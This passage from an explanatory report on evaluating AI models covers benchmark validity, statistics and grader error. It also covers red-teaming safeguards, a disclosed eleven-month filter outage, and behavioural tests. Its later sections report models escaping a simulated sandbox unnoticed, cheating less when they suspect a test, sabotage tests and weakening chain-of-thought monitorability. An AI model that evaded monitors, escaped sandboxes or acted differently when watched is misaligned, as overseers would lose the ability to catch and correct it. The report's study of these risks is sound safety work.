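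Published benchmarks often fall short of this. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% took some of their items from whatever source was convenient. Reusing items this way can distort a test without the score revealing it. For example, if the items come from an exam that bans calculators, their numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic, so a good result does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers. The review covered conference papers up to 2024, so it is only indirect evidence about companies' in-house tests.

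The statistical part of the check comes from the social sciences. Models that do well on one test of an ability should also do well on other tests of it, and their scores should agree less with tests of other abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with each other, so a company that reports both may be reporting much the same thing twice. Safety tests did worse, with benchmarks that shared a label, such as refusal or bias, often ranking the models in nearly unrelated orders.

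A test fails the validity check when its scores track some other concept more closely than the one it is meant to measure. BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social bias, has a question that says only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ accuracy followed rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases. OR-Bench, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests, easily passed the same check.

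Bias tests may agree only weakly because "bias" covers several separate behaviours, so weak agreement does not prove that a test is bad. A company with one bias score should therefore name the behaviour it tested and limit its claims to that behaviour.

### Leakage of test items into training

Contamination occurs when test items or their answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. A developer can search its own training data for the items, which outside evaluators can rarely do. But a search for exact text will miss paraphrases, so the developer should also try to get the answers out of the model directly.

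OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether models had already seen the tasks in that benchmark. In each of its 500 tasks, a model must repair a real fault in open-source software, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI had noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. It then gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the original human-written repair, and 15 turns to get the same details out of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details for some tasks, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

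The clearest sign of contamination is that the model can recite test items word for word. Another is success on a task whose instructions leave out something the model would need to know. A third is a marked drop in score on new questions of the same kind, which Bean and colleagues cite for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. A model may have learned from an item it cannot recite, so failure to recite is weaker evidence against contamination than recitation is for it.

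The best way to keep models from seeing test items in advance is to write new ones and keep them private. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Answers can also leak during the test if the model can look them up online or find a solution file left in the test environment. NAAIMES recommends cutting internet access unless the task needs it, and NIST advises evaluators to review the transcripts for cheating.

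### Sampling error

Even a clean and well-chosen test is only a sample of the questions the team could have asked. Suppose a model gets 80% on a test of 200 items. The standard error, which measures how much the score would vary from one such sample to another, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) ≈ 0.028

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 5.5 points either way, from 74.5% to 85.5%. Now suppose a rival scores 84%. If the two results are treated as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

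√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 200) ≈ 0.038

The rival's lead is then 4 points, give or take 7.5, so this result doesn't show that the rival is the better model. An unpaired comparison would need about 1,450 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size.

If both models answered the same 200 questions, a paired comparison is usually better at detecting a real difference. The team calculates the difference between the models on each question, then the standard error of those differences, using a formula that *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) takes from earlier work by Miller. Suppose the models disagree on only 12 questions and the rival is right on ten of them. Its lead is 4 points, give or take 3.4, so it is probably better. If they disagree on 40 questions and the rival is right on 24, its lead is still 4 points,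 but the margin is 6.2, so the lead could be due to chance. The models' overall scores are the same in both cases, so a report that compares models should include the paired result.

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. If the test really consists of 20 questions in ten wordings each, and the model gets each question either right in all ten wordings or wrong in all ten, the interval grows from 5.5 points to about 17.5. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, cites Miller's finding that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same item. It also reanalyses a public comparison of many models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not statistically significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding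 that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The team must also decide which questions the score should cover. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact test questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The 5.5-point interval is right for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Safety claims nearly always need generalized accuracy, because an attacker will not stick to the test questions. Small tests are therefore a poor basis for a threshold. If the threshold were 24 out of 40, a model that could solve half of all intrusion tasks would still reach it about 13%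 of the time, and one that could solve 60% of them would miss it more than 40% of the time.

### Sensitivity to prompts and settings

To check whether a score depends on incidental choices, the team reruns the test with reworded instructions and different answer formats, and runs each item several times. It also records settings such as how much randomness and reasoning the model was allowed, which provider served it, and whether its safeguards were on. NAAIMES warns that outputs vary even with the randomness setting at zero, partly because of how providers batch requests.

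A test's format can strongly affect its results. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those from HELM, an earlier benchmark study. HELM gave models worked examples before each question, while their own study gave none. On ten benchmarks the rankings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four that required a typed answer to match the key exactly, the correlation was only 0.25. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both studies. But the fuller analysis also found that sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as being meant to measure the same concept.

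A test score is too sensitive to the prompt if it varies more between reasonable prompts than the difference the company wants to report, or if some prompts put it above a threshold and others below. The company should then publish the range of scores. The average is a fair guide to ordinary use, but the highest score should be compared with a misuse threshold, because an attacker will keep whichever prompt works best.

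### Grader error

For code, the grader is usually a program, and programs make mistakes too. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests required a particular function name or another detail that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected correct fixes. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best models had scored 80.3% on it, so if only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten of those percentage points must come from broken ones.

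Companies increasingly use a language model to grade open-ended answers. To check the grader, a company can have people label a sample of outputs, then count separately the harmful outputs the grader missed and the harmless ones it flagged. Even a low rate of false flags can distort the results when harmful outputs are rare. If a grader catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, and 100 of 10,000 outputs (1%) are harmful, it will flag 90 harmful outputs and 297 harmless ones, or 387 in total. The company would then report a harmful-output rate of 3.9%, nearly four times the true rate, and more than three quarters of the flags would be false.

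The team can correct this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for a failure rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Here that gives (0.0387 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.01, or 1%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect grader overstates low rates and understates high ones. With these error rates, the switch happens at a true rate of 23%, so the same grader would make a very harmful model look better than it is.

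The correction's accuracy depends on the human labels used to estimate the grader's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, with error rates close to those in the example. The model correctly matched 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. With 3 errors in 94, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If a harm grader's false positive rate were that uncertain, an observed harm rate of 3.9% could mean that no outputs are harmful or that more than 3% are. Estimating the corrected rate to within half a percentage point would require people to label nearly 6,000 harmless outputs. When harm is rare, most of the labelling should therefore be of outputs that turn out to be harmless.

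The formula also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on every model it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests this using J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from one small model and 0.09 for answers from another. When Fiedler corrected two models' scores using a grader's errors on only one of them, the result in one case confidently put the wrong model ahead. A team comparing two models therefore needs human labels for both, and if J is low for either, it should distrust even the corrected scores.

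Human graders disagree as well. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) had experts rate the neutrality of AI news reporting against written standards. Their agreement was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When experts keep disagreeing about a standard, the team treats this as a sign of ambiguous wording and revises the standard. An automated grader trained on the ambiguous version would have given consistent scores without resolving the ambiguity.

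### Drift after an update

A validated score applies only to the version of the system that was tested. The developer may later retrain the model, edit its system prompt or change a filter, and a provider may serve a compressed copy to save money. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change.

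Detecting a change by re-testing takes some preparation. The method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* starts by comparing two samples from the same model to measure how much the score varies when nothing has changed. An earlier version of the method also used changes with a known effect to confirm that the test could detect them. The team decides in advance which differences are too small to matter, then compares the old and new versions of the model question by question.

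Deciding in advance which changes are too small to matter prevents the common mistake of reading "no significant difference" as "no difference". Suppose the team has decided to ignore changes of up to 3 points. If the 95% interval for the change after an update runs from −6 to +4, the difference is not significant, but the model may have become 6 points worse, so the re-test is inconclusive. If the interval runs from −2.5 to +0.5, the team can reasonably treat the versions as equivalent.

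The test also has to stay comparable from one cycle to the next. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep 65% of their items fixed each cycle and refresh the rest as the subject changes. They keep the whole set private so that developers cannot optimise for it. Updating the grader can also shift the score when the model has not changed. If the team has kept the old outputs, it can regrade them with the new grader and see how much of the shift remains.

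### From a sound score to a safety decision

A score that passes these checks is a sound measurement for the population of questions behind the test, but real use may be quite different. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, most of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had adopted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR adjusted for their strictness. After that adjustment, they would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Some had poor style, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem. The models had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, so the result does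 not show the limit of their ability, but it does show how much people can overestimate a model's usefulness from its benchmark score.

Somebody had to compare the test with the real activity to find that gap, because more statistical analysis of the same 500 tasks would not have revealed it. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate this kind of external validity, along with internal validity and reproducibility.

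Validation also can't determine whether a risk is acceptable, which depends on how severe the harm is and how much of it the company is prepared to cause. If the corrected 1% rate of harmful outputs is accurate, a model that receives a million requests a day of the kind tested will produce 10,000 harmful outputs a day. A company might accept that if the outputs are insulting replies, but not if they are workable recipes for a nerve agent.

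## Red teaming the model and its safeguards

A red team tries to make a model or its safeguards fail, and reads each answer before choosing its next attempt. It can therefore find weaknesses that nobody had thought to write a benchmark question about, but its results are harder to compare between models than those of a benchmark, which puts the same questions to every model.

The US military used the term "red team" in the 1960s for teams that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, and computer security later adopted it for people who try to break into a network to test its defences. The meaning is looser in AI, where Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) notes that people often use "red teaming" interchangeably with capability elicitation. But elicitation shows what a model can do without its safeguards, while red teaming the safeguards shows whether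 an attacker can get the model to do it despite them.

### Planning an exercise

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for a company to settle before, during and after an exercise. The company first specifies which version of the model it will test, which safeguards are on, and whether customers already have access. It then writes a threat model, which describes the attacker, the attacker's goal and the means available. For the misuse filter in the earlier example, the attacker might be someone with basic technical training, an ordinary paid account and a month to spare, who wants help breaking into a company's network. The company also decides in advance what counts as a successful attack and how much risk is acceptable, because otherwise it could call almost any result a pass.

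The design of a red-teaming exercise depends on whether the team wants to find a few examples of weakness, search widely for different kinds of harm, or estimate the risk from one specific weakness. Most of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied had broad aims, such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour. Developers hoped this would produce varied attacks, but some testers with little time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. A company can counter this by setting aside hours for each harm and paying more for a new kind of finding than for another example of a known one.

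Most exercises cover a single model in isolation, which CSET considers too narrow because many of the harms that worry people involve a larger system. An app may pass data between the model and a search engine, and testing the model alone will not reveal a weakness in that connection. Safeguards also work in layers that need testing together. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of AI agents in two stages, and Mowshowitz reports that the second stage reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185. But in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems that the first stage had caught, so a team that tested only the first stage would have greatly overestimated the monitoring.

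Testers should have at least the resources of the attacker in the threat model. A company can rarely give them as many months as a patient attacker has, but it can compensate with better access, such as documents that explain how the filter works. CSET also suggests testing a version of the model without its safeguards for comparison. Suppose testers make the same 100 attempts on both versions and get usable help 60 times from the unguarded model and three times from the guarded one. The safeguards stopped 57 of the 60 attempts that would have worked, or 95%. If the unguarded model had helped only four times, the safeguards would have stopped one of four, or 25%. In both cases the company could truthfully report that 97% of attacks on the guarded model failed.

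### Recording, grading and fixing what the team finds

For each finding, testers should save the whole conversation and record the model version, the settings and the active safeguards. They should also record the hours spent and the failed attempts, because a weakness that turns up on the second attempt is more serious than one that takes two thousand. Someone else should then try to reproduce the result.

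A jailbreak is an input that gets round a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks unblock only minor bad behaviour, while others allow a wide range of harmful outputs. Anthropic makes this distinction in a proposed framework for grading severity, which it published because developers and governments had not agreed on one. Without a standard scale, a company can still grade each finding by how much harm the output could do, how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how reliably it works, and how much skill and time it takes. CSET suggests another measure, edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Researchers could use it to compare the prompts that defeat different versions of the same model. Edit distance is easy to calculate but a poor guide to effort, since an expert might need a week to find a three-word change.

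The company then decides what to fix, who will fix it and who answers for the result. Some weaknesses stay open. According to Mowshowitz, a METR staff member attacked Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. Mowshowitz at first took this as good news, then reconsidered because it meant Anthropic already knew of worse ones. The record should include the reason for leaving each weakness open and the name of the person who accepted the risk.

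A re-test has to do more than repeat the original attack. Engineers who train a filter on 50 successful attacks will usually produce one that blocks those 50, so the company should hold some back as test data. If the engineers see 35 attacks and the new filter blocks all of them and only six of the 15 held back, it has learned those examples and the weakness remains. People who have not seen the fix should also attack it afresh. The team then runs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, because a filter that blocks every question about viruses will also block medical students. Finally, it repeats older attacks to check that the change has not reopened an old weakness.

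### What different attackers tend to find

In-house staff know how the safeguards work, can start before anyone else has access, and can remove one layer at a time to see what it contributes. But they are likely to share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the safeguards. Anthropic plans to complete a list of measures before a model reaches the company's threshold for automated AI research. One is in-house red teaming that finds potential jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. This goal suggests that Anthropic's staff were not already better than those participants, and Mowshowitz describes the company's progress on the whole list as marginal.

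Specialists, contracted or in-house, are most useful when recognising a dangerous answer takes expertise. Feffer and colleagues found that teams of specialists explored risks in more detail than crowds did, had fewer limits on time and computing power, and sometimes had access to a model without its guardrails. The risks they chose to explore depended on who was in the team, so a company that recruits virologists but no chemist will learn little about the model's chemical weapons risks.

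Public exercises bring in far more people, usually for a short time and with only ordinary access. In an early exercise on Claude, Anthropic used crowdworkers and published 38,961 of their attacks, which other developers could use to test their own models. Such a collection is good evidence about the attacks that many people can think of. But crowds under time pressure concentrate on harms that are easy to produce, and Feffer and colleagues warn that harms requiring more complex attacks may go completely untested. CSET values public exercises partly because they give ordinary users a way to report how a model behaves.

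In a bounty programme, the company pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, so it can draw on people it would not have thought to hire. Anthropic runs a programme on the HackerOne platform where security researchers can submit potential jailbreaks for hacking tasks in Claude Fable 5. Because participants choose their own targets and hours, a month without reports is hard to interpret. The safeguards may be strong, or the reward may be too small to interest skilled researchers. The company can tell which only if it knows roughly how many people tried and for how long.

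Automated attackers, which are usually language models, can make more attempts than any human team. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the attackers relied on programs trained to recognise offensive text, so they found only the types of offence in the training data. Newer systems can build on a person's partial success. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes systems built by the American and British government testers that improve an attack step by step. One of them turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one, which works across many harmful requests. Anthropic used the result to improve its safeguards.

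Government testers may also be the strongest attackers available to a developer. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's August report that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels, but he doubts that even the institute is near the limit of what is possible. A developer whose safeguards have withstood attacks by its own staff and bounty hunters should therefore expect a better attacker to get further.

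### The "security theater" critique

Feffer and colleagues warned in 2024 that red teaming was close to security theater when companies and officials offered it as the answer to every worry about AI. Security theater makes people feel safer without making them much safer. A US executive order, for instance, had mentioned red teaming eight times, but its definition of red teaming left open which risks a team should look for, who should take part and what should happen to the findings.

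The study examined six red-teaming exercises, which covered GPT-4, Bing Chat, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude, and a group of models attacked at the hacker conference DEF CON. It also surveyed the research literature and public comments to NIST. Red-teaming practices differed in purpose, what the testers attacked, the people and resources involved, and the decisions that followed. Some organisations held a single round, while others used early results to decide where to look next. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and developers had no standard for what to disclose.

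Feffer and colleagues chose their cases from public reports, and they accept that companies may do thorough work that those reports describe poorly. But their critique is aimed at public claims, and an outsider who cannot see the work has no reason to rely on it. They also cite Wood and Duggan's warning that red teaming "is not an audit", because people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they know of. A company that uses its red team's report as a certificate also gives the team a reason to find few problems.

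CSET heard similar complaints at a workshop in December 2024, where people from universities, government and companies agreed that the field had no best practices for red teaming. CSET stresses that red teaming measures security and does not improve it, although people often take "we will red-team this model for safety" to mean that the model will be safe. As with capability tests, a red team can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. CSET wanted results that would show whether one system had been tested better than another, and participants of all backgrounds wanted more openness. CSET suggests that legal liability might push companies to test more, but the harm from an AI's output is hard to quantify, and a company that tests more need not publish more.

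Some of this has improved. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale and invites outside reports under a public programme. It also says the government testers usefully criticised its evidence requirements and monitoring, in addition to finding individual weaknesses. But the severity scale is one company's proposal, and the planned ISO/IEC standard on red teaming was still unfinished in January 2026. Readers still usually can't tell from two developers' accounts of their red teaming whose safeguards are harder to defeat.

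### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a team draws 3,000 requests at random from a model's traffic and finds no harmful answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean results in a row is (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

A model that fails 0.1% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At 10 million requests a day, a 0.1% failure rate would produce 10,000 daily failures. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. A company that wants to rule out more than ten failures a day therefore needs about 3 million trials without a failure. If the grader misses one failure in ten, the bound from 3,000 trials with no recorded failures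 rises from 0.1% to 0.11%.

The bound also applies only to the kind of request in the sample. If one request in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse, a random sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none, in which case it doesn't test the safeguards at all. It would be better for the team to run 3,000 attempts at misuse. If all of them fail, the 0.1% bound applies to the 1,000 such attempts in each day's traffic, for an upper bound of about one success a day.

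Even this figure holds only if future attempts resemble the sample, and attackers adapt. Suppose a filter has a flaw that only one misuse attempt in a million would hit by chance. A test of 3,000 random attempts has a 0.3% chance of finding it, and at 1,000 attempts a day, someone would hit it about once in three years. But an attacker who learns from each refusal might find the flaw in an afternoon, use it every time after that, and post it online. If half of the daily attempts then use it, 500 succeed each day. More random trials would not solve this problem, since the government testers' automated system found its universal jailbreak by improving on earlier attempts rather than sampling at random.

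The effort needed to break a safeguard is a more useful measure than its failure rate when attackers adapt. A company might report that 50 skilled testers, who knew how the filter worked and had 60 hours each, found no universal jailbreak. That is 3,000 hours of work, which a reader can compare with the time an attacker could put in. The result doesn't guarantee that the filter will hold, because 1,000 people spending three hours each could match that total in the weekend after release, although they may be less skilled and will probably repeat one another's work. If testers do succeed, the company should report how long the first success took and what access it required.

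Some attackers will get through, so companies also need to monitor live use. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation just after it replies. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another program, so they leave out any harm that both missed. At 10 million conversations a day, a 1% rate would also produce roughly 100,000 false alarms, so each assessment includes a priority score for human review. Still, since June the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

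### A filter that was not running

A red team's results apply to the product only if the safeguards it tested are running there. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its filters against biological weapons had not run on one part of its systems for eleven months.

Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025. The Next Web reports that from then until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and give feedback on its answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat model.

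The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. The logs would have shown reviewers that dangerous requests were going through unblocked. Without them, the only way to find such a request was to go back to the raw transcripts. Neither The Next Web nor Mowshowitz reports how Anthropic discovered the problem.

Anthropic had published a risk report in February, while the filters were off. The report had separate sections on real-time filters, offline monitoring, access controls and the bug bounty, but Anthropic now says that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Stronger attacks on the filter would not have exposed this mistake, because the filter could have withstood them wherever it was running. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

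To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

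The review is fairly good evidence about the 62 transcripts that staff read in full, but weaker evidence about the rest, because it would have missed any harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Staff should also have looked more closely at the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's requests would have looked like part of the work. When the zero-failure calculation is adjusted for the small pool, a clean sample of 30 is compatible with up to 34 problem transcripts among the 378. Staff could have settled the question by reading the other 348.

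In a second problem on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, this gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Mowshowitz concludes that someone who claims to have beaten Anthropic's filters may well have gone around them without a jailbreak.

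Anthropic says that the eleven-month gap makes other, similar problems more likely. A blog post on the disclosures, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), recommends two engineering measures to help catch them. One is to keep logging separate from the switch that controls blocking, so that staff can turn off the filter without losing the record. The other is to send known dangerous test requests through the system regularly and raise an alarm if one gets past. A daily test request on the contractor platforms would have revealed the missing filter within a day. A company can also check for filters that report no flags over millions of exchanges, since they have probably stopped running.

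These checks help only on the routes a company remembers to test. Anthropic had left the contractor platforms out of its February assessment, so a test schedule based on that assessment's list of routes would have missed them too. A better list starts with server records of who has sent requests to each model. Staff can then confirm that the filter has processed the traffic from every route.

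## Testing how the model behaves when it may know it is being tested

Capability tests measure what a model can do, while behavioural tests measure what it tends to do when it has a choice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured both in one experiment in 2026. Researchers told models to try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitoring program watched their actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the results, gives figures for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. On the behavioural side, the model refused in 64% of its runs. Its capability showed in the least protected sandbox, where 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm. If it refused as often in that sandbox as elsewhere, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there (0.36 × 0.45). A company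 that published only the refusal rate would leave out how often the model escapes undetected when it does try.

### Ways of testing behaviour

In a simulated workplace, testers give the model a job, files, tools, and an opportunity to misbehave. AISI worked with Anthropic to use this method to test whether models helping with safety research inside an AI company would sabotage the research. It tested early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such sabotage could make later models less safe without anyone noticing, so a company can't wait for it to show up in real use.

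Good scenarios take time to build, so companies also automate the probing. A second model plays the user, and sometimes the tools, over many turns and adapts to the replies. A judge model then grades the transcripts. Anthropic calls this an automated behavioural audit. It can cover far more situations than people could write, but the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes as the automated graders of benchmark answers.

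Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a reviewer can search it for plans to cheat or deceive. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a test in which models could use clues to answer questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. Searching the reasoning is therefore better at catching complicated schemes than simple ones, which a model can carry out without writing anything down. White-box methods, which examine the calculations inside the model, can detect some of what the written reasoning leaves out, but usually only the developer has the necessary access.

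Real use provides the most direct evidence of how a model behaves, but most of that evidence arrives after the decision to release. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A pilot before general release gives a company some of this evidence earlier. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) discusses Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which covers behaviour in pilot use as well as an automated audit, white-box work and tests by AISI.

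### Why a clean result may not carry over

Suppose an agent comes across a colleague's password during a test and doesn't use it. The agent may generally respect other people's accounts, or it may do so only in situations that look like tests, and the transcript can look the same in both cases. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, therefore makes a good test result weaker evidence of how the model will behave in deployment.

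METR's main disagreement with Anthropic over Opus 4.6 was about evaluation awareness, which METR thought might have weakened the results of the company's behavioural tests. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

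However, a model can recognise a test without acting differently, and when it does act differently, it doesn't always behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study published by OpenAI, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. The models worked as agents on long tasks in which they met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations than in real use.

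Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or false. The gap between evaluation and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For example, an agent that mistakes a blocked file for a test of persistence may look for a way round the block when it should stop.

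An outside experiment found the more worrying kind of shift, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an environment with a tempting shortcut, then added a line to the instructions saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also hinted at the benchmark's purpose, so the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the purpose matters more than the bare fact of a test. If the result holds up, a company that tested Fable 5.2 in an obvious behavioural benchmark would see only about a fifth of the cheating it would see without the added line.

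### Measurements from late 2026

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI published relevant figures between September and December 2026, but they measured different things. In 96% of runs in AISI's pre-release test of Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure does not measure whether this changed the model's behavior.

In Anthropic's system card for the same model, awareness of being tested seemed to affect a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts from the automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the scoring. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. The 43% counts transcripts that scored 6 or higher, which means that the internal activity connects awareness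 of a test with something the model chose to do. The share in which the model merely recognised a test may well be higher.

cheema objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in direction or in size. That is a serious omission. A transcript would count towards the 43% if the model dropped a plan to cheat because it suspected a test, and also if it took a risk because it thought the consequences were imaginary. Readers would need to correct for the first by trusting the model less and for the second by trusting it more.

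OpenAI's figures concern whether reviewers can still rely on a model's written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes the company's finding that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. When AISI tested this with mathematics problems, GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve only those that would take about six. In its own tests, OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

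Monitors that read only a model's actions are also getting less reliable. In the sandbox experiment, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's figures, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that takes long reasoning. Newer models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that AISI has no data on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

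### Realistic tests and comparison with real use

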